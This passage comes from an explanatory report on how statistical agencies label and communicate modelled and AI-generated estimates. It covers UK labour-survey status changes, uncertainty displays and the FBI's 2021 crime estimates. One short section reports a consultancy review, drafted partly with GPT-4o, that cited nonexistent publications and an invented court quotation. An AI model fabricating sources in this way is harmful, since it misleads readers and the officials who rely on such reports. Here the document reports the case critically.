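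The flag also doesn't show whether the country accepted the estimate. An international agency has to ask the national office to validate the agency's estimate, but the office has two weeks to reply, and a failure to reply counts as consent. Development Initiatives cites a UN Economic Commission for Europe study of 38 mostly European countries, which found that agencies' contact details for national offices were often out of date. Some offices may therefore have been treated as consenting to figures they never saw.

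### How much of a database is modelled

Flags make it possible to count how much of a database comes from models. *Data gaps affecting health-related sustainable development goal indicators* (Adib, Salama and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count for the health figures in the UN database, done by researchers at the World Health Organization's European office. They chose 43 indicators from the WHO's work program and downloaded the data on September 9, 2025. They built a grid with a cell for every combination of indicator, breakdown, country and year from 2015 to 2024, and treated any cell without a number as missing.

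| Source of the figures | Indicators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 21 | 49% |
| Empirical data only | 15 | 35% |
| Both | 7 | 16% |

The 49% is less precise than it looks. Adib and colleagues don't explain how they sorted the indicators, and they note that the database has little information on how agencies made the estimates. If they used the nature codes, any mistakes in those codes would have affected the count. The paper describes the 21 indicators as relying "solely" on estimates, but the European office's announcement, republished by EMPHNET as *Persistent data gaps undermine key health-related goals, new study finds*, uses "primarily". "Primarily" is safer, because international estimates often use countries' own data as an input.

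The count is also of indicators, and estimates probably make up a larger share of individual figures. Adib and colleagues found that estimated indicators generally cover more countries than empirical ones. If they covered twice as many, for example, estimates would make up about 74% of the figures in those two groups, compared with 58% of the indicators.

The 14 child mortality series cover 194 countries over 10 years, so they should contain 27,160 values. Of these, 2,716 are missing, exactly the one in ten that would be missing if every country had figures for nine years and none for the tenth. Such complete coverage suggests that models filled gaps, since many countries don't count child deaths fully every year. By comparison, 62% of the values are missing for births attended by skilled health staff, which the UN database classed as country data in Malaysia's case.

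Gaps in a table show where nobody has measured anything, although a table filled in with estimates may look like better data. Adib and colleagues warn that global estimates can give the impression that enough data already exist and so discourage spending on new surveys.

The health indicators don't seem unusual. Development Initiatives analysed 2019 data for 194 indicators across all the goals and found that country data were the main source for only 44%.

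### A flag for machine-learning output

Adding a letter for machine learning to the SDMX list would be easy, because SDMX has revised the list five times since 2009. Users would then know that an algorithm was involved but, as with E, not how far to trust the figure.

A useful flag would record at least four facts. For the language model that codes occupations in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau has already disclosed most of them:

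| Fact | Census Bureau's coder | Use for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Language model chose the code, with no clerk | Separates machine codes from clerks' codes |
| Model version | Llama-based coder, in use since late 2025 | Shows whether a jump in the data coincides with a new model |
| Date of training data | Answers that clerks coded in 2024 | Warns that the model may handle newer job titles badly |
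| Error rate | About 6% at a threshold of 0.82 | Allows a correction to totals |

These facts are the same for every answer that one version of the model coded, so the agency could store them once in a public register and give each record a short code that points to the entry. The record could also hold the model's score for that answer, so researchers could set a stricter threshold.

The 6% is an average, and error rates differ between occupations and change over time. The register would therefore need to list error rates for broad groups of occupations, along with the date of the validation sample.

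Published totals need a different kind of flag, because a total usually combines several methods. The Toxics Release Inventory's rule of naming only the method that accounts for the largest part of a figure would hide too much. Publishing the share of a total that came from the model would be more informative. For occupation in the American Community Survey, that share is about 68% of answers.

Existing systems can already record some details about model-generated estimates. The UN database has a comment field and fields for upper and lower bounds, and SDMX advises agencies to add free text where a code needs explaining. But software can't easily filter free text, so a separate method field with a short, fixed set of codes would work better.

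The Office for National Statistics is considering a narrower flag for follow-up questions in Survey Assist. It would cover part of the method and none of the other three facts. An agency that runs its own model already knows the version and the training date, so it could publish them with little effort. Publishing the error rate would take more work, because each update needs more expert coding.

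## Labels on whole publications and the rules that require them

Flags on individual figures are a poor way to warn readers about problems with a whole survey, so agencies also label entire series and releases. The UK's labels are the most useful to study because an independent regulator can remove them and has often done so recently. They show how far somebody has reviewed a series, but almost nothing about whether a model produced it.

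### What the labels mean

In the UK, "official statistics" is a legal category that depends on who produced the figures. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) defines them as statistics from government departments, the devolved governments and other listed bodies. Some become "accredited official statistics" after the Office for Statistics Regulation, the authority's regulatory arm, assesses them against the Code. Others are "official statistics in development", a temporary label for series that the producer is still testing with users. This label was "experimental statistics" until September 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics' guide to it.

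| Label | Who applies it | What it means | Labour market example, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited official statistics | The regulator | The series passed an assessment | Badge on the monthly labour market release |
| Official statistics | The producer | A listed body published the series and should follow the Code | Survey-based unemployment rate |
| Official statistics in development | The producer | Testing is unfinished | Count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits |
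| No official status (research) | The producer | The method is at an early stage | Survey estimates adjusted with payroll records |

A modelled figure can have any of these labels. The Government Statistical Service's *Labelling official statistics* (2019) lists nowcasts, projections and forecasts among the outputs that can be official. It also warns that people outside government are very unlikely to see a meaningful difference between official statistics and other numbers the government publishes.

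Producers apply and remove the "in development" label themselves. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) advises them to publish early tests as research, and to move to the label once the method gives "sufficiently robust figures". They can drop it when they are confident that the method works. Under the guidance, while the label is in use, each release should open with an account of its methods and quality, and the producer should publish a development plan.

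Accreditation is harder to gain. A department's chief statistician has to request an assessment, and the regulator can later suspend or cancel the status if a series falls substantially short of the Code. A new method or data source alone is not enough reason to do so. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reports 4 suspensions and cancellations in the year to spring 2024, 16 the next year and 23 the year after.

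Several European agencies still use the older name, "experimental statistics". ELSTAT, Greece's statistical authority, applies it to new or innovative official statistics under evaluation, according to its *What we define as Experimental Statistics*. The Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Experimental Statistics* page also warns that these statistics may have higher uncertainty. The US Census Bureau publishes "experimental data products", which may not meet all its quality standards.

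### The UK labour force figures since October 2023

The Labour Force Survey is the main source of the UK's unemployment rate. During the pandemic, its interviewers telephoned households instead of visiting them, which worsened nonresponse bias. By the third quarter of 2023, only 12.7% of households were responding.

On October 24, 2023, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) withheld the latest employment and unemployment figures from its Labour Force Survey and published substitutes, including an unemployment rate of 4.2%. Its *Labour market overview, UK* (2023) explains that statisticians derived the substitutes from the growth rates of payroll tax records and of the Claimant Count, the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. For example, if the survey had last found 1.40 million unemployed people and the Claimant Count had since risen by 2%, this kind of calculation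 would give about 1.43 million.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculated the substitute figures by assuming that benefit claims and unemployment move together, although some unemployed people claim nothing and some claimants have jobs. The substitutes were therefore model-based estimates, and the ONS labelled them "experimental". The payroll series in the same bulletin covers all payrolled employees, but it had the same label because its methods were still under development. Readers could not tell from the label which figures were close to a full count and which were stopgap projections.

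The regulator removed the survey's accreditation in November 2023. The survey figures had returned by the bulletin for December 2023 to February 2024, labelled "in development". The label was applied to a decades-old survey under repair, though it normally suggests something new. The ONS brought back face-to-face interviews, paid respondents more, hired interviewers and updated the weights.

The problem also spread to statistics that have little to do with unemployment. The Annual Population Survey reuses Labour Force Survey interviews, and other producers use both surveys. Fourteen of the 16 suspensions and cancellations in the year to spring 2025 were linked to these surveys.

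The response rate recovered to 21.3% in early 2025. Even so, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) found in April that the ONS had fully met only four of twelve recommendations, and that the sample was still too small for detailed regional analysis. The survey then missed about 1,200 household interviews in May and June because of a staffing error, or 19% of those expected from the affected part of the sample.

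On August 11, 2026, two ONS directors argued in a letter to the regulator, *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* (McKeown and Woolford, 2026), that response levels were now similar to those before the pandemic. The figures would therefore move from "in development" to plain "official statistics". But the ONS would not seek to have them reaccredited, because it wanted to save that effort for the survey's replacement.

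Ed Humpherson, the regulator's director general, agreed to change the accreditation from suspended to cancelled. In *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, he attributed the change to the length of the suspension and the ONS's decision not to reapply, and said it did not reflect concerns about quality. The change covers 20 sets of statistics from eight producers, including figures on smoking, well-being and the Welsh language.

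One set of figures thus received a better label but lost its accreditation in the same exchange of letters. The term "official statistics" also covers series that the regulator has never assessed, so readers can't tell from it that these figures were once accredited. Under practice 3.10 of the Code, a release must state its status and draw users' attention to any loss of accreditation.

It is difficult to label a whole release accurately when it combines many sources. The web page for the August release of *UK Labour Market* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) describes the statistics as accredited, but its list of data marks most of the survey tables as "official statistics". The entry for revisions to the employment rate has two labels, "in development" and "official statistics". The October *Labour market overview, UK* (Office for National Statistics, 2026), which reports the unemployment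 rate, still has the accredited badge at the top. The badge may be right for other figures in the overview, but readers looking for the unemployment rate will probably assume it applies to that too. The Office for National Statistics (2025) handled this better in November 2025, with a notice that the bulletin mixed accredited statistics with others in development.

The ONS has also tested a way to correct the Labour Force Survey. *Investigating non-response to the Labour Force Survey using administrative data*, published in September 2026, links respondents to payroll records and adjusts the survey weights to match. Payroll employees appeared to be under-represented in the survey in 2019, over-represented from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and under-represented again afterwards. The adjusted estimates are labelled "not official statistics", which is correct for a proof of concept. The label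 describes how far the method has been approved, and the adjusted figures could still be more accurate than the official ones.

The sources still conflict. Curtis (2026), in *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, pointed out in November that the official unemployment rate had fallen to 4.6% while benefit claims rose and the number of payrolled employees fell by 32,000. Some conflict is normal because these are different measures, but Curtis, a Labour member of Parliament, argues that it has grown. The replacement survey will have a full readiness assessment in July 2027. If it passes, the ONS will switch its headline figures to the new survey in November 2027, according to McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*.

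### What the rules ask of modelled figures

None of the ten standards in the UK Code mentions models, but their general requirements cover model-based estimates. Producers must "be clear about the methods used", "communicate the uncertainty in estimates" and, "where possible", quantify error, including bias. Nobody can measure the bias of many model-based estimates, so a producer can follow the Code without publishing a figure for it.

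The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance for Models* defines a model as "a tool used to create statistics, or to extract meaning from data", and covers both linear regression and machine learning. Under the guidance, developers should ask whether they need a model at all, consult the people who will use its output, explain the risks and trade-offs, and check that it treats groups fairly. But the regulator states that the guidance is not a regulatory document for AI. Its 2026 report described the use of AI in official statistics as apparently still limited and recommended that the National Statistician's Office set out how existing standards apply to AI.

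The main US rule for surveys is Statistical Policy Directive No. 2, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2006. It requires both direct and model-based estimates to use "accepted theory and methods". Under the directive, "error estimates must be calculated and disseminated", as with the 90% intervals on county poverty rates. Agencies should also document their models well enough for others to reproduce the results. The directive is older than most machine coding. Under it, agencies should verify at least a sample of the codes that staff assign by hand, and the same check would make sense for codes that software assigns.

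The Census Bureau has its own quality standards, including a separate one for estimates from models. That standard covers small-area estimates and seasonal adjustment, and staff must evaluate and document the models they use.

One of the 16 principles in the European Statistics Code of Practice requires agencies to measure and document both sampling and non-sampling errors. Non-sampling errors include those from a wrong model. Another principle, professional independence, protects the choice of model. Statistics Poland's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) explains that it means freedom from political pressure over methods, data sources and the timing of releases.

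The most specific rules come from health research. GATHER, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting, is an 18-item checklist that a group convened by the World Health Organization produced in 2016. Researchers must explain how they chose between candidate models, say how others can get their code, and state "which sources of uncertainty were, and were not, accounted for". If GATHER applied to the 2021 population estimate for Papua New Guinea, the list of omitted sources would have to include uncertainty in the corrected number of buildings.

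UNECE's 2025 framework for responsible AI in official statistics gives agencies practical guidance, with examples, on fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, according to a summary in The Living Library.

| Rule | Who checks | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice | Office for Statistics Regulation | Public reports and letters; 23 suspensions and cancellations in the latest year |
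| Guidance for Models | Users of the guidance, with tick-box lists | Little, since it is voluntary for most users |
| Directive No. 2 | Office of Management and Budget, when it approves a survey | Agencies' applications are public, but mostly concern plans for collecting data |
| Census Bureau standards | The bureau itself | Managers need a waiver if they can't meet a requirement |
| European Code | Independent experts, in peer reviews | Public reports on each country; latest round from 2021 to 2023 |
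| GATHER | Researchers, who fill in the checklist; some journals ask for it | Varies by publication |
| UNECE framework | Nobody outside the agency | Little, since it is voluntary |

Eurostat's news item *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025) describes the peer reviews as evaluations of whole national systems, so a reviewer can find that an agency documents its methods well without looking at any particular modelled series. The UK has the strongest enforcement, but its Code is vague about models. GATHER is detailed but relies largely on researchers' own reporting. The two could be combined fairly simply if the UK regulator asked for a GATHER-style list of omitted uncertainties whenever it assessed a model-based series.

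### The US order on "gold standard science"

President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", on May 23, 2025. It applies to scientific information that federal agencies produce or use, and its demands concerning models are more concrete than those of most statistical codes:

- Agencies must publish the data behind influential scientific information, along with the models and, where applicable, their source code, subject to legal limits.
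- Staff who use scientific information in decisions must document uncertainties, including "how uncertainty propagates throughout any models".
- Communications that rely on a model should mention the material assumptions behind its results.

The monthly US job count seems to qualify as influential, since markets and the Federal Reserve react to it. Under the order's approach, the announcement would mention that the figure relies on an assumption that firms open and close in a typical pattern, and would explain how an error in that assumption affects the headline number.

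Critics object to who judges compliance with the order. Each agency head appoints a senior official to oversee the rules and handle alleged violations, and that official can be a political appointee. Scientists who signed an open letter against the order argued that appointees could use its demanding language to discredit research they disliked. The risk is greater for modelled figures, because a critic can call any model's assumptions inadequate. In the UK, a regulator that reports separately from the statistics producers judges this kind of compliance. The disclosure requirements themselves closely resemble GATHER's and would benefit readers under any administration.

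### Reports drafted with generative AI

Generative AI can affect the text of a government publication as well as its figures. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

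The department posted a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that its authors had used a language model, GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

A label on the original report would have given readers a reason to check the references, but it would not have corrected them, and Rudge found the errors without one. Checking that every reference exists takes a few hours and would have prevented most of the damage, whether or not anyone disclosed the use of AI.

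Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations, including public bodies, to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone other parts of the act, but not this one. National authorities enforce the duty, and each member state decides to what extent it can fine its own public bodies.

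The duty does not apply if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The article sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. Statistical agencies normally review their bulletins and take responsibility for them, so an agency could draft every bulletin with a language model and not disclose it. If the Deloitte report had been published in the EU after August 2026, the publisher could probably have claimed this exception, since the consultancy and the department had presumably both read the text before publication.

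The argument for the exception is reasonable if reviewers check the facts as well as the prose. A reader mainly needs to know that somebody is answerable for the text, and a notice about software that corrected the grammar would be useless. Article 50 concerns text, images, audio and video, so it is unlikely to cover a table of occupations that a language model coded, even though errors there are harder for a reader to spot than an invented reference.

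### When every release has the same warning

Critics of labelling object that a general disclaimer on every release is uninformative, and as a matter of probability they are right. Suppose that 20 of an agency's 100 releases depend heavily on a model. If all 100 have the disclaimer, the chance that a release with the disclaimer is one of those 20 is still 20%. If the agency instead labels 18 of the 20 and mistakenly labels 8 of the other 80, the chance rises to 18 in 26, or 69%. Even an imperfect label is informative as long as the agency leaves it off most of the releases that don't depend heavily on a model.

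The UK survey shows how a specific warning can become a general one. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) first labelled the unemployment figures "in development", readers learned that something had changed. In early 2024 the ONS warned of "ongoing challenges with response rates and levels", and it repeated that sentence in its bulletin for June to August 2025. By then the response rate had risen considerably from its 2023 low, so the warning no longer reflected how bad the problem was.

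Its April 2026 advice was more useful. It urged caution with detailed estimates and with comparisons across periods when the survey's operations had changed, so a reader could trust the national rate more than the rate for a small group. The regulator has since recommended that reports on major surveys explain what the estimates can support and where the evidence is too weak.

General statements can at least prompt journalists and regulators to ask which statistical series are affected. In its May 2026 statement of compliance with the Code, DSIT, then the UK's science and technology department, disclosed that it uses large language models to capture publicly available data for its statistics. The passage doesn't identify the series.

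A warning on a modelled figure should name the assumption and its likely effect. For the US rent index in March 2026, one sentence would have been enough: "This 12-month rate assumes that rents did not change in October 2025, which probably makes it 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points too low." The agency would have had to drop the sentence in April, when newly collected rents closed the gap.

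## Telling readers how uncertain a figure is

A good warning tells readers roughly how large the error in a figure could be. Few published figures come with one. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, found that official statistics communicate uncertainty to a limited extent and not prominently, often through caveats that users may never read. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) lists nine options for communicating uncertainty, from a full probability distribution to an explicit denial that any uncertainty exists.

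### From a verbal warning to a fan chart

The simplest way to tell readers that a figure is uncertain is to say so in a sentence. In the summer of 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) told readers that its estimates of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, were "subject to more uncertainty than usual" because of the lockdowns. Readers learned that the error had probably grown, but not how large it was.

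Rounding is a less explicit signal of uncertainty, and it can mislead. The FBI put the number of murders in the United States at 22,000 in 2020 and 22,900 in 2021, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *FBI Releases 2021 Crime Statistics*. Rounding to the nearest hundred suggests an error of 50 at most, but the real uncertainty was far larger, because the FBI did not regard the difference of 900 as statistically significant.

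A margin of error gives the size of the uncertainty directly. The ONS estimated that UK unemployment fell by 119,000 in the year to early 2019, with a 95% margin of ±96,000. Written as a range, this is a fall of between 23,000 and 215,000, which makes it easier to see that the fall could have been very small.

Large tables have no room for a range beside every cell, so some agencies use asterisks or letter grades. These usually depend on the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate. The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses asterisks, and Statistics Canada uses letters in some of its surveys, including those of farms:

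| Relative standard error | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | No mark | A, excellent |
| 5% to 10% | No mark | B, very good |
| 10% to 15% | No mark | C, good |
| 15% to 25% | No mark | D, acceptable |
| 25% to 35% | One asterisk, use with caution | E, use with caution |
| 35% to 50% | One asterisk, use with caution | F, too unreliable to publish |
| Over 50% | Two asterisks, too unreliable for general use | F, too unreliable to publish |

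When the standard error is 40% of the estimate, Australia publishes the figure with a warning, while Canada withholds it. In the earlier example of a small county, the survey's poverty rate of 24% had a standard error of 6 points, or 25% of the estimate, which would get an E. The modelled rate of 19.2% had a typical error of 2.7 points, or 14%, which would get a C, though it would deserve that grade only if the model was right.

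Relative standard errors also make small percentages look less reliable than large ones with the same standard error. If 2% of people have an illness and the standard error is 0.6 points, the relative standard error is 30%, and the figure gets an asterisk. The 98% share without the illness has the same standard error but gets no asterisk, although the two figures contain the same information.

The US National Center for Health Statistics avoids most of this problem by judging percentages mainly on the width of their 95% confidence interval. It suppresses a percentage (leaves the cell blank) if the interval is 30 points wide or more, or if the sample has fewer than 30 people. It normally publishes percentages with intervals of 5 points or less. Between those limits, it suppresses the figure if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate. The 2% would pass because its interval is about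 2.4 points wide.

Suppression protects careless readers but removes information from careful ones, who could have combined several noisy figures into a useful one.

A fan chart shows the spread of likely values. The Bank of England draws GDP growth as a set of shaded bands, and expects the true figure to fall in the darkest, central band 30% of the time. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 30%, so the whole fan covers 90%. The fan also covers past quarters, because the Bank expects the ONS to revise its figures for them. According to Galvão and Mitchell, the fan is almost as wide one quarter in the past as one quarter in the future.

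Readers can use a figure's revision history to work out how uncertain it is. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an "advance" estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then second and third estimates, and later annual revisions. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis keep the old versions. Some agencies arrange their revision histories as a revision triangle, a table with a row for each release and a column for each period, so that reading down a column shows how one figure changed.

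Galvão and Mitchell used past revisions to measure the uncertainty in UK GDP. Over four years, the first estimate of annual growth typically moved by 0.7 percentage points, and the revisions had a standard deviation of 0.8. A first estimate of 1.5% therefore has a 90% range of about 0.2% to 2.8%, if future revisions resemble past ones. Neither the ONS nor the agencies of the other G7 countries published a sampling or non-sampling error for GDP.

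### What an interval leaves out

The US Census Bureau's annual report on household income, like most survey releases, gives 90% intervals for sampling error alone. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that a separate document describes other errors without measuring them. His *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. "Transitory" uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, as with GDP. "Permanent" uncertainty remains because some survey questions are never answered. "Conceptual" uncertainty is about what a figure should measure, as with the seasonal adjustment of employment figures.

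Suppose an agency samples 1,000 people, 800 of them answer, and 40 of those are unemployed. It publishes a rate of 5% with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The calculation assumes the 200 people who didn't answer are like those who did. If none of them were unemployed, the rate in the full sample would be 4%. If all of them were, it would be 24%.

Manski recommends that agencies publish such bounds even when they are wide, because the width reflects real ignorance. Critics call these bounds too wide to be informative, and a range of 4% to 24% would be little use to a central bank. An agency could also make a weaker assumption than that nonrespondents match respondents perfectly, such as that their unemployment rate is between half and twice the respondents' rate. The range then narrows to 4.5% to 6%, before sampling error. This seems the most practical version, though the agency would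 have to defend its choice of "half" and "twice" in public.

Models add other sources of error:

| Source | Usually published? | How an agency could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Standard error from the sample design |
| Nonresponse | Rarely | Bounds like those above |
| Choice of model | Rarely | Produce the figure with several plausible models |
| Training data | Almost never | Retrain on resampled or altered training sets |
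| Missing groups | Almost never | Compare with a census or register, or test assumptions about the group |

Retraining is practical for a small text classifier but usually not for a large language model that another organisation trained. With such a model, the agency can only vary the instructions and the model version and see how much the total changes.

An interval from a model can be narrow and still miss the true value, because it is calculated by assuming the model is right. The automatic coder described earlier reported a share of 6.15% when the true share was 5%. If the agency treats the codes as correct, 10,000 records give a 95% interval of 5.7% to 6.6%. A million records narrow the interval to 6.1% to 6.2%, which still excludes the true share. Small-area models can fail the same way, because the mean squared error that agencies report for them also depends on the model's assumptions.

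### How readers react to ranges

Agencies worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in the UK and one on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence explaining that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

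The table shows the pooled results of the four online experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect compared with the number alone | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but barely changed their view of those who produced it. The sentence reduced trust more, but it gave no idea of the size of the error, and a sentence that did might do better. No format increased trust, though some loss of trust in a number is reasonable when the number is uncertain.

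In the second experiment, with 877 people, halving or doubling the width of the range did not clearly change how uncertain the number seemed. Readers noticed the range but couldn't judge whether it was wide, so agencies need to add context, such as whether the margin is larger than the change reported in the headline.

In the third experiment, with 1,200 people, adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty. The general public may therefore learn very little from a series title containing "modeled estimate," even if a statistician learns a good deal from it.

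The fourth experiment used migration, a more divisive topic, and a nationally representative sample of 1,050. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less from the start, but reacted to the range the same way as everyone else.

On October 15, 2019, the BBC showed visitors one of three versions of a real story about the unemployment rate. It gave the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the analysis, the range raised perceived uncertainty slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations, and had no significant effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. These readers had chosen to take the survey, and about three-quarters were men and three-quarters had degrees. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) reported a later experiment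 on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. They found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

Galvão and Mitchell asked whether people both understand and tolerate information about uncertainty. With ONS funding, they surveyed 3,045 UK adults in November 2018, when annual GDP growth was 1.5%, and 4,201 in August 2020, when GDP had fallen by 21.7%. A control group read the usual headline sentence. Other groups saw verbal warnings, a 60% interval, a shaded bar, a bell curve or, in 2020, a chart of past estimates with intervals.

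People in the control group already expected some error. When asked in 2020 how high and how low the true figure could be without surprising them, they gave answers 12 points apart on average. The interval and the shaded bar each narrowed this gap by about 3.5 points, while the verbal warnings made no significant difference. Even with these two formats, the gap averaged more than 8 points, compared with a 90% range of about 2.6 points based on past revisions.

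Participants also chose, from seven options, the chance that growth was within 0.3 points of the published figure. The correct answer was 30%. In 2020, 10% of the control group chose it, compared with about 17% of those who saw the interval or the bell curve. Random guessing would have produced about 14%, so although the best displays helped, few people read them precisely.

The displays worked best for people who knew what GDP was, had heard of the ONS, and trusted it. For everyone else, the numerical displays had little or no effect on how well they judged the probabilities, and the verbal displays made their judgments worse.

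Galvão and Mitchell conclude that the displays did not reduce trust in the ONS. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked about trust before showing the displays and afterwards asked why the ONS revises GDP. In 2020, 22% of the control group blamed vested interests, and no display changed that share by more than 3 percentage points.

Their benchmark for a correct answer in 2020 may also have been too narrow. It used the standard deviation of revisions from 1993 to 2013, but Galvão and Mitchell note that revisions are often larger at economic turning points and that they expected more revisions during the pandemic. A display that leads people to narrow their expectations helps them only if the interval it shows is wide enough.

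None of these experiments tested a figure labelled as produced by a model or AI. A label such as "produced with AI" describes only a method and, unlike a range, doesn't show how wrong the number might be. Van der Bles and colleagues call information about the quality of the underlying evidence "indirect uncertainty" and leave its effects to future research. An AI label on its own is more like the vague sentence than the range, so it could plausibly reduce trust without helping anyone judge the figure.

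### The argument over "incredible certitude"

Manski (2018) calls the habit of publishing exact numbers that the evidence can't support "incredible certitude". In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, he objects to it on principle and because it leads to worse decisions. Someone who treats an estimate as the truth has no reason to hedge against error or pay for better data. A ministry that believed Papua New Guinea had exactly 11,781,559 people, for example, would see no point in a follow-up survey.

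Manski's opponents mostly argue from experience. The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical offices defend their numbers because Congress might cut their budgets if it doubted the numbers. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis wrote in 2014 that most users prefer a single figure. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski, "The client needs a point." Economists also like to repeat a story in which President Lyndon Johnson was given a forecast as a range and asked for a single number instead.

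Manski looked for research showing that people can't cope with uncertainty and found little. Clinical psychologists study "intolerance of uncertainty", but they link it to an anxiety disorder that affects at most about 7% of people at some point in their lives. This doesn't answer the political objection, because politicians without the disorder may still ignore a range, as Johnson did. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they tested the public, not ministers who want a single number for a speech.

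A better defence of single figures is that they give people with different interests a common starting point. Both parties in Congress use the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what a bill will cost. In 2010, for example, the office estimated that President Obama's health reforms would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. If it published only a range, each party could quote the end it preferred.

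Manski's proposal largely meets this objection. The office would publish a low and a high estimate and could keep a central figure between them. Van der Bles and colleagues also recommend giving a number followed by its range. Manski warns that if the office publishes exact scores instead, the agreement to accept them may break down once a disgruntled group attacks them.

The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics was dismissed in August 2025 after the bureau reported large downward revisions to the job count. Publishing exact figures had not protected her. A prominent statement of how much the count is usually revised might not have either, but it would have given readers something to compare the revisions with.

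Hullman (2022), a computer scientist who advised President Biden's science council on communicating uncertainty, suggested making government data look imprecise by default so people come to see error as normal. She also advised reporting every expected form of error, including nonresponse, instead of just one.

### The FBI's crime estimates for 2021

The FBI's figures for 2021 show what can happen when an agency publishes its uncertainty. Police forces in the United States report crimes to the FBI voluntarily. In 2021 the FBI replaced its old reporting system with a more detailed one, the National Incident-Based Reporting System, and stopped accepting data through the old one. Many forces weren't ready. Only 52% of agencies sent a full year of data, and the police departments of New York and Los Angeles sent none, according to CNN (2022). The agencies in the new system covered 65.7% of the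 population, according to *Variance Estimation*, by the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics.

RTI International, a research organisation, estimated the national totals with statistical models. In August 2022, two months before the release, the Bureau of Justice Statistics published a guide explaining the method and how to read confidence intervals.

The FBI's *2021 Crime in the Nation Summary* (2022) reported a 4.3% rise in murders and noted that the change was not statistically significant. Overall violent crime fell 1%, which was also not a significant change. In a press release quoted by NewsNation, the FBI concluded that "the overall message is that crime remained consistent".

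Journalists took opposite messages from the same numbers:

- Fox News' *US murder rate continued grim climb in 2021, new FBI estimates show* used the 4.3% and ignored the significance test in its headline.
- NBC News' *U.S. murder rate stayed flat in 2021 after soaring in 2020* treated the lack of significance as a finding of no change.
- JURIST's *FBI reports homicide increase in 2021, experts warn data is misleading* (2022) reported the rise and the doubt together.

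The first two headlines claimed more than the estimates supported. A change is "not significant" when error in the data could account for it, which does not show that nothing changed. *Up, Down, or Sideways?* (Lohr, 2022) explains that so much data was missing that only a huge change in crime could have been statistically significant. For example, if each year's murder total had a standard error of 4% and the two errors were independent, the change would have a standard error of about 5.7%, and the FBI could not have called any rise below about 11% significant.

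Death certificates, which cover nearly every death, recorded 24,576 homicides in 2020 and 26,031 in 2021, a rise of 5.9%. Their definition differs slightly from the one police use, but they suggest that murder did go up and that "flat" was the less accurate headline.

Neither the "climb" headline nor the "flat" one conveyed the uncertainty, which partly supports the view that people ignore ranges. But the summary's wording made the uncertainty easy to leave out. Its sentence on murder paired an exact percentage with a technical conclusion, and a journalist in a hurry could report either one alone. The FBI could have begun by saying plainly that murders may have fallen or risen and that these data were too incomplete to show which.

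The intervals also depended on the assumption that crime in the areas of the missing forces changed as it did elsewhere, apart from differences the models could adjust for, such as city size. The missing third of the country was not a random sample, since it included the two largest cities, and JURIST noted that New York and California have lower murder rates than the average state. If crime there changed differently for reasons the models left out, the intervals were too narrow.

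## Analysing estimates as if they were measurements

Researchers often download official microdata or tables and run regressions on them, for example to estimate how much more union members earn than similar non-union workers. Statistical software treats every value as a measurement, even if a model supplied it. The resulting errors can be large, and more data does not remove them, because they come from how the model works, not from chance.

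### The union wage gap

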